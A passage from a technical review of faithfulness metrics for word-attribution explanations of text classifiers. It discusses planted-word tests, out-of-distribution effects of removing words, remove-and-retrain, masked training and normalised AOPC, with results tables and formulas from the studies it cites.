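| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
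| Random | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The beam search did best relative to the other methods when only one label had an added sentence. That design suits the measure. Deleting the sentence makes the text look exactly like one with the other label, so the removal has a large effect. When both labels have an added sentence, deleting it leaves a text with no clue rather than the opposite clue. In that design, the search did worse than LIME, occlusion and even the plain gradient. High comprehensiveness therefore went with identifying the planted words in some designs but not in others.

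Occlusion scored best on the top-word flip test with the natural sentences, but it ranked last among the explainers when replacements spread the clue over the whole text. If a dozen words all indicate the label, removing any one of them hardly changes the classifier's output.

Precision is hard to interpret for the longer clues. The scoring counts every word of the inserted sentence as important, but a classifier that sees "This is a great movie!" may need only "great". An accurate explanation would then leave out "is" and "a" and score lower as a result. The same problem applies to the replacements, where a classifier might rely on punctuation alone. The ordered pair that Bastings and colleagues used is less prone to this problem, because neither token indicates the label without the other.

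Tests with planted words also show only how an explainer handles the rules that researchers chose to plant. Bastings and colleagues tested two kinds of model on two-label English tasks, with one training run each, and they caution that other rules or larger models might give different results. The differing results of the two studies support this caution. The gradient method scored at least 0.99 with invented tokens in BERT on film-review sentences, but only 0.51 when a single ordinary word marked one of RoBERTa's labels.

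### Explaining a classifier that has learned nothing

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) generated 20-token texts from a tiny vocabulary, such as random sequences of full stops and commas, and assigned the labels at random, so nothing in a text can indicate its label. Over many texts, the word an unbiased explainer ranks highest should therefore fall in each of the 20 positions about equally often.

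They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a redesigned BERT released in 2024, ten times each on three datasets of this kind, and applied six explainers. Their main score measures how far the observed spread of top words is from an even one, from 0 for no bias to 1. The gradient method had the strongest position bias in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. With BERT, it scored 0.39, 0.53 and 0.44 on the three datasets, while LIME scored 0.15, 0.23 and 0.24. ModernBERT showed less position bias than BERT on two datasets and the same on the third, but its explanations more often favoured particular tokens.

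Kamp and colleagues then checked whether comprehensiveness and sufficiency would expose the gradient method's bias. Neither did, because both scores were close to 0 for every explainer. The researchers conclude that these measures are unsuitable for detecting such bias in models that failed to learn their task.

That conclusion may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The paper describes the scores as changes in the probability of the true label, and here the true labels are assigned at random, with equal odds. Suppose removing a word lowers the probability of label 0 by 0.3 and so raises that of label 1 by 0.3. The drop in the true label's probability is then 0.3 for the half of such texts with label 0 and −0.3 for the half with label 1. The average tends to 0 whichever word the explainer ranked first and however strongly the classifier reacts to it. If the scores had tracked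 the predicted label, as in the usual definition, the measures could have differed.

The gradient method may still be faithful despite this bias. Random labels ensure that a token's position carries no information about the answer, but the trained network's output might still depend more on the first token than on the others. The explainers give different results for the same network, which Kamp and colleagues take as evidence that at least some of them add a bias of their own. Part of the difference could also arise because some explainers measure the slope of the output and others measure the effect of removing a token.

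Their second experiment uses texts made of three real sentences, which either all describe causes or all do not, and the classifier has to tell the two kinds apart. Each set of three appears in all six orders, so if position does not matter, the top word should fall in each third of the text equally often. The classifiers learned this task almost perfectly. BERT's explanations leaned slightly towards the last sentence, and ModernBERT's were mostly closer to even. On texts about causes, however, ModernBERT's bias was 0.11 with SHAP and 0.01 with LIME, so someone using SHAP would have reached a different conclusion from someone using LIME about which part of the text the model relies on.

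### When explainers agree with each other

Kamp and colleagues also noticed that the explainer that differed most from the others usually had the strongest bias, and they cautiously suggest that an outlier is more likely to be unreliable. In the artificial experiment, this pattern partly follows from how bias and difference are calculated. If five explainers spread their top words fairly evenly and the sixth does not, its uneven spread makes it both biased and different from the others.

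A more recent result suggests that agreement between methods is no substitute for testing them. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie (2026) studied attributions for features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into more interpretable parts. The methods' attributions correlated with one another, with coefficients between 0.42 and 0.80, but they agreed poorly with the measured effects of intervening on the features. Methods that share an assumption can share its errors. This seems just as possible for word-level attributions, though the study did not test them.

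Xie also used pairs of texts that differ only in a known piece of sentiment. When the sentiment had been added, the attributions identified it fairly well, scoring 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When it had been deleted, they scored 0.520. Zhou and Shah had the same problem in their experiments with one marked label, and had to leave out every text whose only clue was that nothing had been added. A list of word scores has no entry for a missing word, so no word-level measure can test whether an explainer detects one.

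## Whether removing words is a fair test

Removing "superb" and "moving" from the toy review leaves "film slow ending", which no reviewer would write. The toy classifier only adds up weights, so it scores this fragment the same way it scores a full sentence. A neural network learns from complete texts, and its training does not ensure sensible output when the main words are missing. Such a fragment is an out-of-distribution input, meaning a text unlike those in the model's training data. If the probability of "positive" falls after a removal, the cause may be the lost evidence or the strangeness of the remaining text, and a score-difference measure cannot distinguish between them.

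In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) trace the most concrete version of this objection to a 2019 paper by Hooker and colleagues and cite 14 other papers that raise the same concern.

### Confident answers from a single word

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed that networks can behave oddly on fragments of text. They used input reduction, which removes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the rest, and repeats this as long as the prediction stays the same. They tested it on questions about a paragraph, questions about a picture, and pairs of sentences where the network predicts whether the second follows from the first. They shortened only the question or the second sentence. On average, they could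 cut questions to 2.3 words and second sentences to 1.5 words without changing the prediction.

One of the questions was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The network picked the right answer from the paragraph even when the question was cut to the single word "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The rationale "did" would therefore score −0.13 on sufficiency, which is better than the 0 that the full question would score. People struggled to understand such fragments. Their score on the paragraph questions fell from 81 to 32 out of 100, and when they had to choose between a reduced question and random words from the same question, they split almost evenly.

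Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to overconfidence. Training rewards a network for confident outputs on real text but never for uncertain outputs on nonsense. They report similar results for sentiment analysis, so the problem isn't limited to tasks with two inputs.

Removing words can leave odd text, which can distort a removal test in either direction. The classifier's score may fall even though little evidence was removed, which makes comprehensiveness too high, or stay high even though the evidence was removed, which makes comprehensiveness too low.

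### The reply that the model really does this

Faithfulness concerns what the model does, including on text that makes no sense to people. Another of Feng and colleagues' questions is where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. In the paragraph, the Broncos practised in one place and their opponents in another. Nobody could answer the question without the word "Broncos", but the network gives the same answer with about the same confidence, so occlusion would leave "Broncos" unhighlighted. Feng and colleagues call this a failure of the model and not of the explainer, which seems right, because highlighting "Broncos" would be plausible but unfaithful.

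Hase and colleagues accept much of this reply. They write that, for a given trained model, replacing the words is unambiguously what lowered its confidence. A different model, one that had seen such fragments in training, might have responded differently.

Hase and colleagues' own objection is that an explanation can be socially misaligned, meaning that it conveys something other than what people expect. People expect it to reflect what the model learned about each word from its training data, but on inputs unlike that data, the model's output also depends on accidents such as its random starting weights.

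Their example is a classifier trained to rate the sentiment of single words. If the test replaces the word with a mask symbol, every score depends on the output for a symbol that never occurred in the training data. Suppose the classifier gives "superb" 0.9 and the mask symbol 0.3, a drop of 0.6. A second training run might produce the same output for every real word but 0.8 for the mask symbol. The drop for "superb" would be only 0.1, although the two classifiers would agree on every text a user could submit.

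Researchers can test how much of a network's behaviour on fragments is accidental in this way. Feng and colleagues fed 50 reduced sentences for each of the three labels to a second network with a different design, and it made the same prediction as the first network on 81.3% of them. Two networks guessing at random among three labels would agree about a third of the time. Accidents of one training run can't explain this agreement, so the networks had probably learned some of the same cues from the data. Some of these cues may come from the second sentences in this dataset, which Feng and colleagues say contain traces that give away the label even without the first sentence.

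The reply therefore works best when the test removes one or two words and the aim is to learn what this particular model does. It is weaker when the test removes most of the text. The network can answer from "did" alone, but this doesn't show that it relied on "did" when given the full question.

### What takes the place of a missing word

There are several ways to remove a word, and each gives the classifier a different input.

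| Method | What the classifier receives | How it can affect the test |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A shorter text | The remaining words become neighbours and can form new phrases |
| Mask token | A symbol for a hidden word | BERT-type models know the symbol from pre-training, but may forget it in fine-tuning |
| Unknown-word token | A symbol for words outside the vocabulary | The classifier may have learned little about the symbol |
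| Zero embedding | A vector of zeros | The vector matches no word, and nothing teaches the model that it means absence |
| Attention mask | The full text, with the word hidden from the other words | The position stays, but the model may never have seen such a gap |
| Replacement by a language model | A fluent text with a new word | The new word brings its own evidence, or is the original word again |

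Masked sentences are normal only for the pre-trained BERT model, as Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*. The mask token seems a natural choice for replacing words because BERT learned by filling in masked words, but fine-tuning on complete texts moves the classifier away from such input. Pre-training also usually masks no more than about 15% of the tokens, while a removal test may mask nearly all of them.

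Hase and colleagues compared all of these methods except the unknown-word token. They used each method to remove the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured how far the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa fell. The attention mask and the mask token reduced accuracy least. On film-review sentences, BERT's accuracy fell up to 10.5 points further with zero embeddings than with mask tokens, and RoBERTa's fell up to 4.7 points further with deletion than with the attention mask. Two papers can therefore report different results for the same explainer because their software removes words differently.

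Hase and colleagues take a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the input is more normal for the model. This is only a rough guide, because Feng and colleagues' networks kept their predictions on clearly abnormal fragments. Replacing words with a language model's choices often lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the best method did, but accuracy can also fall on fluent sentences because the new words suggest a different label.

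### Tests that favour explainers with the same method

Replacing a word with likely alternatives should avoid odd text altogether. In a method called input marginalization, BERT proposes words $\tilde{w}$ for the gap, and the classifier's outputs for them are averaged by their likelihood:

$$\bar{f}_i = \sum_{\tilde{w}} p(\tilde{w} \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{i \to \tilde{w}})$$

The attribution of word $i$ is the output for the original text minus this average. The method's inventors reported that it beat older kinds of occlusion. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui et al., 2021) reproduced that result but showed that it depended on the test. The original test, like the method, used BERT to replace words, and the ranking changed when the test deleted words instead.

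The table shows the area under the probability curve as the test removes the top 20% of words, so lower is better. The classifier is BERT, and e-SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs.

| How the explainer removes a word | SST-2, test deletes | SST-2, test replaces | e-SNLI, test deletes | e-SNLI, test replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.424 | 0.507 | 0.251 | 0.333 |
| Padding token, standing for zeros | 0.437 | 0.497 | 0.280 | 0.324 |
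| Unknown-word token | 0.446 | 0.505 | 0.374 | 0.364 |
| Replacement by BERT | 0.473 | 0.492 | 0.391 | 0.282 |

On both datasets, the replacement explainer ranks best when the test replaces words and worst when it deletes them. Pham and colleagues conclude that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias in principle. An evaluator can at least check for this bias by running the test with two removal methods and seeing whether the explainers' ranking changes.

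Replacement also has a defect that no choice of test can repair. If BERT gives the original word a probability of $p$, the drop in the classifier's probability is

$$f(x) - \bar{f}_i = (1-p)\left(f(x) - m\right)$$

where $m$ is the average output for the other candidates. Suppose BERT guesses "superb" in the toy review with a probability of 0.97 and its other guesses are neutral. The drop is 0.03 × 0.366, or 0.011, although the classifier depends on "superb" more than on any other word. In "hot air balloons", BERT can guess each of the three words from the other two. Their attributions stayed near zero even after Pham and colleagues gave the classifier's last layer random weights, three times over. BERT guessed the missing word correctly in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the dataset, so this affects a large share of words.

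Balkır and colleagues avoid BERT for this reason. They fill each gap with one to seven tokens from a generative model. They want to explain why a classifier labels a text hateful, so they train the generative model only on neutral texts. Otherwise it might fill the gaps around a word such as "women" with new abuse, and the test would attribute the effect of that abuse to the word. The fills are more varied, but the explanation depends on a second model and on the texts used to train it.

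### One deletion seldom matters, but many do

Pham and colleagues also measured how much deleting words lowers accuracy. Deleting one word lowered it by 3.5 points on film reviews, 4.9 on sentence pairs and 1.1 on questions about long passages. This fits Zhou and Shah's finding that removing a random word seldom flips the label. Deleting about half the words, as LIME does to create variants of a text, lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points.

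Using more natural text did not clearly improve explainers that remove one word at a time, though it helped LIME a little on tests that retrain the classifier. The out-of-distribution objection therefore seems weak against a test that removes a single word, and much stronger against scores averaged over removals that continue until half the text or more is gone. For comprehensiveness with cut-offs of 1% to 50%, the strength of the objection is in between. It is stronger for sufficiency than for comprehensiveness, because sufficiency's smallest cut-offs keep only a word or two.

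### Retraining on the shortened texts

Hooker and co-workers proposed training on the shortened texts so that they are no longer unfamiliar to the classifier. Their method, remove and retrain (ROAR), removes the highest-ranked words from every training and test text, trains a new classifier on what is left and measures its accuracy. If the explainer found the informative words, the new classifier should do badly.

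In Pham and colleagues' results, the test worked roughly as intended. Their classifier for film reviews had an initial accuracy of 92.6%. After they removed 10% of the words and retrained, accuracy was 89.2% when the words were chosen at random and 74.6% when they were the ones occlusion ranked highest. The new classifiers had trained on texts with missing words, so unfamiliarity with such texts can hardly explain the difference of about 15 points.

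*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) lists three drawbacks of retraining: it takes a lot of computation, it leaks the correct label, and it measures a different model from the one that needs explaining. As an example of the computation involved, Pham and colleagues trained five classifiers for each explainer at each of three removal levels. ROAR also cannot score the explanation of a single decision, because it processes all the explanations together.

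The toy review suggests how removing words can leak the label. A correct explainer removes "superb" and "moving" from a positive review and leaves "film slow ending", still labelled "positive". From a negative review it removes the criticism and leaves the praise. The new classifier can then learn that "slow" indicates a positive review. Its accuracy stays high, so the explainer scores poorly even though it ranked the words correctly.

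Accuracy can also stay high because other words repeat the evidence. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore removed words in stages, retraining the model and computing a new explanation after each stage. If they remove "great" first, the new explanation can highlight "superb" next. They tested four explainers on eight datasets with LSTMs and RoBERTa, and found that an explainer's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task.

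### Training the classifier to expect gaps

A fix that takes less computation is to include texts with missing words in the classifier's original training. For each training text, Hase and colleagues add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5% to 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. On texts with missing words, accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher than with ordinary training, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared.

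In theory, this also gives the score drop a clearer meaning. A classifier that has learned well from such copies should output the probability of the label given only the words that remain. Comprehensiveness is then the difference between that probability for the full text and for the text without the rationale.

Training the classifier on texts with gaps changed the scores a great deal. Hase and colleagues searched random sets of words for the best one. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the best comprehensiveness they found fell from 0.558 with ordinary training to 0.316 with the new training. On sentence pairs, small sets of words could preserve the ordinary classifier's full confidence, but with the new training even the best sets lowered confidence by 0.154. They infer that the measures are easier to satisfy when the classifier sees inputs unlike its training data. Another possible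 reason is that a classifier trained on gaps learns to rely more on the remaining words, which would lower comprehensiveness even if the older scores were correct.

The ranking of the explainers was more robust. LIME beat integrated gradients on comprehensiveness on all five datasets in the main comparison, with either kind of training. But the new training did reverse one ranking on sentence pairs, between LIME and Anchors. Anchors looks for words whose presence nearly always keeps the prediction the same. LIME had worse sufficiency than Anchors without the new training (0.200 against 0.119, where lower is better) and better sufficiency with it (0.271 against 0.310).

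Madsen, Reddy and Chandar developed the idea for RoBERTa. They leave half the texts in each training batch intact and mask words in the other half, at a rate drawn at random between 0% and 100% for each text. They found no loss of accuracy on 16 datasets. When every word was masked, leaving only the text's length as a clue, RoBERTa with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than a program that always guesses the most common label. This is good evidence that it had no sensible response to masks.

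A classifier trained on texts with randomly masked words may still not be suited to texts in which an explainer selects the words to mask. Madsen and colleagues therefore used a statistical test to compare the network's internal values for each explainer's masked texts with those for randomly masked validation texts. When the classifier had been trained with masking, the explainers' texts passed in almost all cases. They acknowledge that passing doesn't prove a text is normal for the model, but earlier studies hadn't checked this.

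Their measure then masks the top-ranked words in steps, recomputes the explanation after each step, and compares the fall in accuracy with the fall from random masking. On film reviews, occlusion scored 171, close to the 187 of a beam search, while integrated gradients scored 106 and the plain gradient 40. Occlusion had done much worse than LIME in Zhou and Shah's tests. Recomputing the explanation at each step probably helps occlusion, because it reveals redundant words one after another. However, the result applies to a series of explanations, and a user normally sees only the first.

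Masked training took about twice as many passes through the data, and up to three in five runs of the larger RoBERTa failed to converge properly on two artificial tasks. The method also works only with models that have a mask symbol, and the classifier's owner has to adopt it before deployment.

Feng and colleagues instead fine-tuned the network to be as uncertain as possible on the fragments that input reduction produces. Accuracy on normal texts hardly changed, and the shortest version of a question that preserved the answer grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on average. One question that had been reduced to "did" was now reduced only to "spend Astor money on ?". Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts did not produce this improvement, which is a reason to doubt that training with random gaps is always enough.

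In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues extended the idea to the whole training of a language model. They argue that the usual methods explain models that weren't trained to make such explanations valid, and they want explanations to use interventions the model encountered in training. Their model, Steerling-8B, is trained to restore masked tokens, with anywhere from none to all of the text hidden. It therefore learns to treat a mask as missing information, so masking a token to measure its effect gives the model a familiar kind of input.

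Such a model has to be built from scratch. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Because the amounts of computation differed so much, this comparison doesn't isolate the design's effect on performance. The advantage could fade if a company later fine-tuned the model as a classifier on complete texts only, as Balkır and colleagues describe for BERT.

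### Masking each word in part

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* keeps the classifier as it is and softens the removal. The test sets a random part of each word's embedding to zero:

$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is a list of zeros and ones, and $q_i$ is the chance that a number in the embedding is kept. For soft comprehensiveness $q_i = 1 - a_i$, so important words lose most of their embedding. For soft sufficiency $q_i = a_i$, so they keep most of it. If we scale the toy attributions to 1 for "superb" and 0.5 for "moving", soft comprehensiveness erases all of the embedding of "superb" and about half of that of "moving". Neither test needs a cut-off, and both use the sizes of the attributions as well as their order.

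The soft versions had a higher average diagnosticity, but not on every task. For news items, soft sufficiency scored 0.294 and the ordinary version scored 0.385. Also, a partly erased embedding, like a vector of zeros, doesn't represent a real word.

A more serious problem is that the amount erased depends on the attributions. If an explanation gives every word a score of 1, the soft comprehensiveness test erases the whole text, which produces the largest possible drop, and the soft sufficiency test erases nothing, which produces no drop. An explanation with no information therefore gets a perfect score on both tests. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* includes what looks like a similar case, a news article for which integrated gradients gave all the words nearly equal importance. That explanation scored 0.997 and 0.962, where 1 is perfect. Requiring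 all explanations of a text to have the same total attribution would prevent this.

*Noiser* (2025), which proposes an explainer for large language models, uses the soft measures instead of ordinary removal and adds the two scores. Under the original formulas, an explanation that assigns 1 to every word would get the highest possible sum.

### How far the objection reaches flips and nudges

Flip counts have the same problem because they also remove words. The top-word flip test is affected least, since it removes only one. With the fraction to flip, a higher result means that more of the text was removed before the label changed. In Nguyen's film reviews, the true ranking's result came from nearly complete texts, while the random ranking's came from heavily cut ones, where an overconfident network may keep its label with no evidence left or change it arbitrarily. Averaging flips over many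 cut-offs includes the same heavily cut texts. Comparing labels instead of probabilities does not help, because Feng and colleagues' fragments also kept the label.

Finding the smallest perturbation that flips the prediction avoids the problem of missing words, though a nudged embedding may still be unlike any input in the training data. Yin and colleagues add that removal tests what would happen if the important words did not exist, while nudging tests what would happen if an adversary changed them. Finding that a small nudge flips the prediction therefore can't confirm that a word's absence would have mattered. Testing that requires some form of removal, and the most defensible version removes few words, uses more than one removal method, and compares the result with removing the same number of random words.

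## Whether scores can be compared between models

Hase and colleagues searched for the highest comprehensiveness they could find without using an explainer, and the best score was lower when the classifier had been trained on texts with gaps. A change in the model can therefore change the score by itself, so a better score doesn't by itself show that one model's explanations are more faithful than another's.

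Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show in *Normalized AOPC* that the best and worst possible AOPC scores differ between models, even on the same text. They found eleven studies at leading conferences and journals that had compared AOPC across models, including those by Hase and colleagues and by Chrysostomou and Aletras, and warn that these studies' conclusions may be misleading.

### Two models with perfect explanations

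Their simplest example has two linear models. Each takes four words, worth 1 if present and 0 if removed:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4 \qquad f_2 = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

Both models output 1 for the full text, and the weights are exactly the right explanation for both. Removing the words from largest weight to smallest lowers the output as follows.

| Words removed | Drop in $f_1$ | Drop in $f_2$ |
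|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average (comprehensiveness) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Two perfect explanations therefore get different scores. Sufficiency, which Edin and colleagues compute by removing the lowest-ranked words first, is also better for $f_2$ (0.35 against 0.50, where lower is better).

The scores differ because $f_2$ gets most of its output from one word. If $w_{(1)}$ is the largest weight, $w_{(2)}$ the next and so on, the best comprehensiveness for a linear model with $N$ words and positive weights is

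$$\text{comp} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{N-i+1}{N}\, w_{(i)}$$

The largest weight counts in every step of the average, but the smallest counts only in the last. If a model's output of 1 is spread evenly over four words, no explanation can score above 0.625, whereas an explanation of a model that uses a single word can score 1. Edin and colleagues accept that it may be good for a model to rely on few words, but think researchers should measure this separately.

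They suspect that flip measures have the same fault, but they do not test this. Their paper does not use a label threshold, but adding one to their two models shows that the suspicion is right. Suppose the label is "positive" when the output is above 0.5. Removing the top word lowers the output of $f_1$ to 0.6, and removing a second word lowers it to 0.3, so the label flips only after the second removal. The output of $f_2$ falls to 0.3 after one removal, so its label flips then. The fraction to flip is therefore 0.5 for $f_1$ and 0.25 for $f_2$, and the top-word flip test gives 0 for $f_1$ and 1 for $f_2$.

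Letting the words' values change continuously doesn't avoid the problem. The smallest change to the top word that reaches the threshold is then 0.5 divided by its weight, which is 1.25 for $f_1$ and 0.71 for $f_2$. Even stability comparisons between model families could be affected, because the two largest weights in $f_1$ differ by only 0.1 and a small edit could easily swap their order.

The correlation version of sensitivity-n is better for comparing models, because the correct explanation of any linear model gets a correlation of 1 wherever the correlation is defined. Edin and colleagues expect it to perform poorly when words interact, as it did with the classifier that detects "superb" or "brilliant".

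### Interactions also change the limits

Two more of their models show what interactions do to AOPC. One works like a review in which either of two words is enough, and the other like "not bad", where both words are necessary:

$$f_3 = 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4) \qquad f_4 = 0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4)$$

There are only 24 possible orders of removal, so the lowest and highest AOPC for each model are easy to find. The last column of the table gives the average AOPC over all 24 orders, which is the expected score of a random ranking.

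| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, weight spread out | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| $f_2$, weight on one word | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.625 |
| $f_3$, either word is enough | 0.325 | 0.60 | 0.417 |
| $f_4$, both words necessary | 0.65 | 0.925 | 0.833 |

The worst possible ranking for $f_4$ scores higher on comprehensiveness than the best possible ranking for $f_3$, so someone who compared the two models by this metric would prefer the explanations of $f_4$ however bad they were.

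Trained networks also differ in the AOPC scores they can reach. Edin and colleagues computed exact limits for 339 Yelp reviews of at most 12 words. The highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model and poor for the second.

### Rescaling between the worst and best scores

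Their remedy, normalised AOPC, measures where a score lies between the two limits:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{low}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{high}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{low}}}$$

The correct explanations of $f_1$ and $f_2$ now both get a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0, the best value on each scale.

For short texts, Edin and colleagues find the limits by trying every order of removing the words, which means 479 million orders for 12 words. The same limits can be found exactly with less computation, because the score after each removal depends only on which words are missing, not on the order in which they were removed. The model needs to run only once on each of the 4,096 subsets of the 12 words, and a standard shortest-path calculation then finds the best and worst orders. This should be practical for texts of up to about 20 words, the length of a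 typical film-review sentence.

For longer texts, they use the beam search that Zhou and Shah proposed as an explainer, running it once to find the highest score and once to find the lowest. The search takes on the order of $B N^2$ runs of the model, where $B$ is the beam size and $N$ is the number of words. With BERT, a beam of 5 and an A100 graphics processor, it took about a minute for a text of 100 words and about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens. Researchers need to compute the limits only once for a given model and dataset, because they can use the same limits for every explainer.

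To choose the beam size, Edin and colleagues start with 1 and double it until the limits stop changing. A beam of 5 was enough for four of the five datasets, but the AG News stories needed 1,000, although half of them had 37 words or fewer. They speculate that some words in these stories matter only when several are removed together, which a narrow search would miss. According to the formula, a 37-word story with a beam of 1,000 takes about as many runs as a 512-token text with a beam of 5, though each run is faster on a short text.

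A beam search can also miss the true extremes. The limits it finds are then too close together, and an explainer that found a better order than the search did would score above 1. If the limits stay the same when the beam width doubles, that is some evidence that the search has found the best order, but not proof.

Even with exact limits, rescaling fixes only the two ends of the scale and not the score of an uninformative explanation, a problem that Edin and colleagues do not discuss. From the table above, a random ranking has a normalised score of 0.5 on both linear models, 0.33 on $f_3$ and 0.67 on $f_4$. A score of 0.5 is therefore better than chance on $f_3$ and worse on $f_4$. Comparisons between models should also report the normalised score of a random ranking, which takes very little extra computation.

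### How much the rankings change

Edin and colleagues tested eight explainers on 12 models built on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. They ranked the models for each explainer and the explainers for each model, before and after normalising the scores. The table gives Kendall's correlation between the rankings before and after normalising, which is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap.

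| Texts | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Explainers, comprehensiveness | Explainers, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

A correlation of 0.25 means that about three in eight pairs of models swapped order. The 0.25 comes from the dataset whose limits were hardest to find. On the three sets of reviews, the models' rankings by comprehensiveness mostly held, while their rankings by sufficiency changed more. Each ranking covers only some of the 12 models, so one swap can change a correlation a lot.

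The explainer rankings were more stable. On a single text they cannot change, because normalising applies the same formula to every explainer's score. Rankings averaged over many texts can change, because normalising gives more weight to texts whose limits are close together. Studies that compare explainers on one model, like most of those in the earlier sections, are therefore fairly reliable without normalising. Edin and colleagues recommend normalising for any comparison between models, even two copies of one network trained from different random starting weights.

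Some gaps between models remained after normalising. The explainer DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through all the layers of a transformer, had a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa on the longer Yelp reviews. Both models were trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suggest that this RoBERTa model fits the explainers' simplifying assumptions less well. Random rankings may also score differently on the two models, which could account for part of the gap.

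### Why similar models react differently to masking

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, looked for the cause of such differences in pairs of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. They ranked the words with integrated gradients, replaced them one by one with the unknown-word token, and recorded when the label flipped. Their score, fidelity, is one minus the average fraction of words replaced when the label flips, so higher is better. A text whose label never flips scores 0. The last column of the table follows from the two before it.

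| Texts and model | Macro F1 (accuracy balanced over labels) | Fidelity | Labels that never flip | Share of words masked when a label does flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | 91.0 | 49.1% | 35.0% | 24% |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 92.0 | 45.5% | 35.5% | 29% |
| Wikipedia comments, BERT | 90.3 | 30.4% | 9% | 67% |
| Wikipedia comments, RoBERTa | 90.7 | 11.8% | 86% | 16% |
| Civil Comments, BERT | 83.6 | 10.3% | 88% | 14% |
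| Civil Comments, RoBERTa | 83.0 | 5.0% | 94% | 17% |
| Climate tweets, BERT | 65.0 | 67.8% | 5.5% | 28% |
| Climate tweets, RoBERTa | 74.6 | 72.2% | 14% | 16% |

The two classifiers are equally good at labeling Wikipedia comments as toxic or not, but their fidelity differs greatly. BERT looks better because its labels nearly always flip eventually. If we exclude texts whose label never flips, RoBERTa looks much better, since its labels flip after 16% of the words and BERT's after 67%. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on how the experimenter treats those texts.

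About 91% of these comments are not toxic, and deleting words from a polite comment does not make it toxic. Since 91% of BERT's labels flipped, BERT must have labelled many harmless comments as toxic once they consisted mostly of unknown-word tokens. RoBERTa seems to have kept labelling such strings "not toxic". Neither response reflects how well integrated gradients explained the original prediction. Crothers and colleagues add that RoBERTa's low score is arguably a strength, because an attacker cannot easily change its label by removing words.

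They also measured how far masking moves a model's internal representation of a text away from those of normal texts. On short film-review sentences, masking two words moved the representation well outside the usual range. On the Wikipedia comments, RoBERTa's representations moved less than BERT's, which may be why RoBERTa's labels flipped so rarely. They propose calling the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking" instead of interpretability.

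An earlier study had reported that adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading texts to the training data, makes explanations more faithful. Crothers and colleagues trained 32 models this way, using four kinds of attack, and found no consistent effect across datasets, but their table shows a pattern within datasets. On unaltered texts, fidelity rose in all 16 cases for the two sets of online comments, in one case from 5.0% to 86.9%. For film reviews and climate tweets, it changed by less than four points in every case. The explainer was the same throughout, so the most likely reason is that the training changed how the models label damaged comments.

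In their work on Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues count attributions as faithful only if the model was trained on the altered inputs and the attributions predict the effects of the alterations to within a stated tolerance. By this definition, the scores in the table would be evidence of faithfulness only if the models had learned to handle texts full of unknown-word tokens.

### Large language models in 2026

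Researchers have been slow to adopt normalisation in recent studies of large language models. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) compare models before and after pruning, in which they remove up to 16 attention layers to reduce the compute needed to run the model. They applied LIME and SHAP to five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency often got worse after pruning, even when accuracy held steady. They used the unnormalised versions of both measures, although two of the team, Maistro and Ruotsalo, also co-wrote *Normalized AOPC*.

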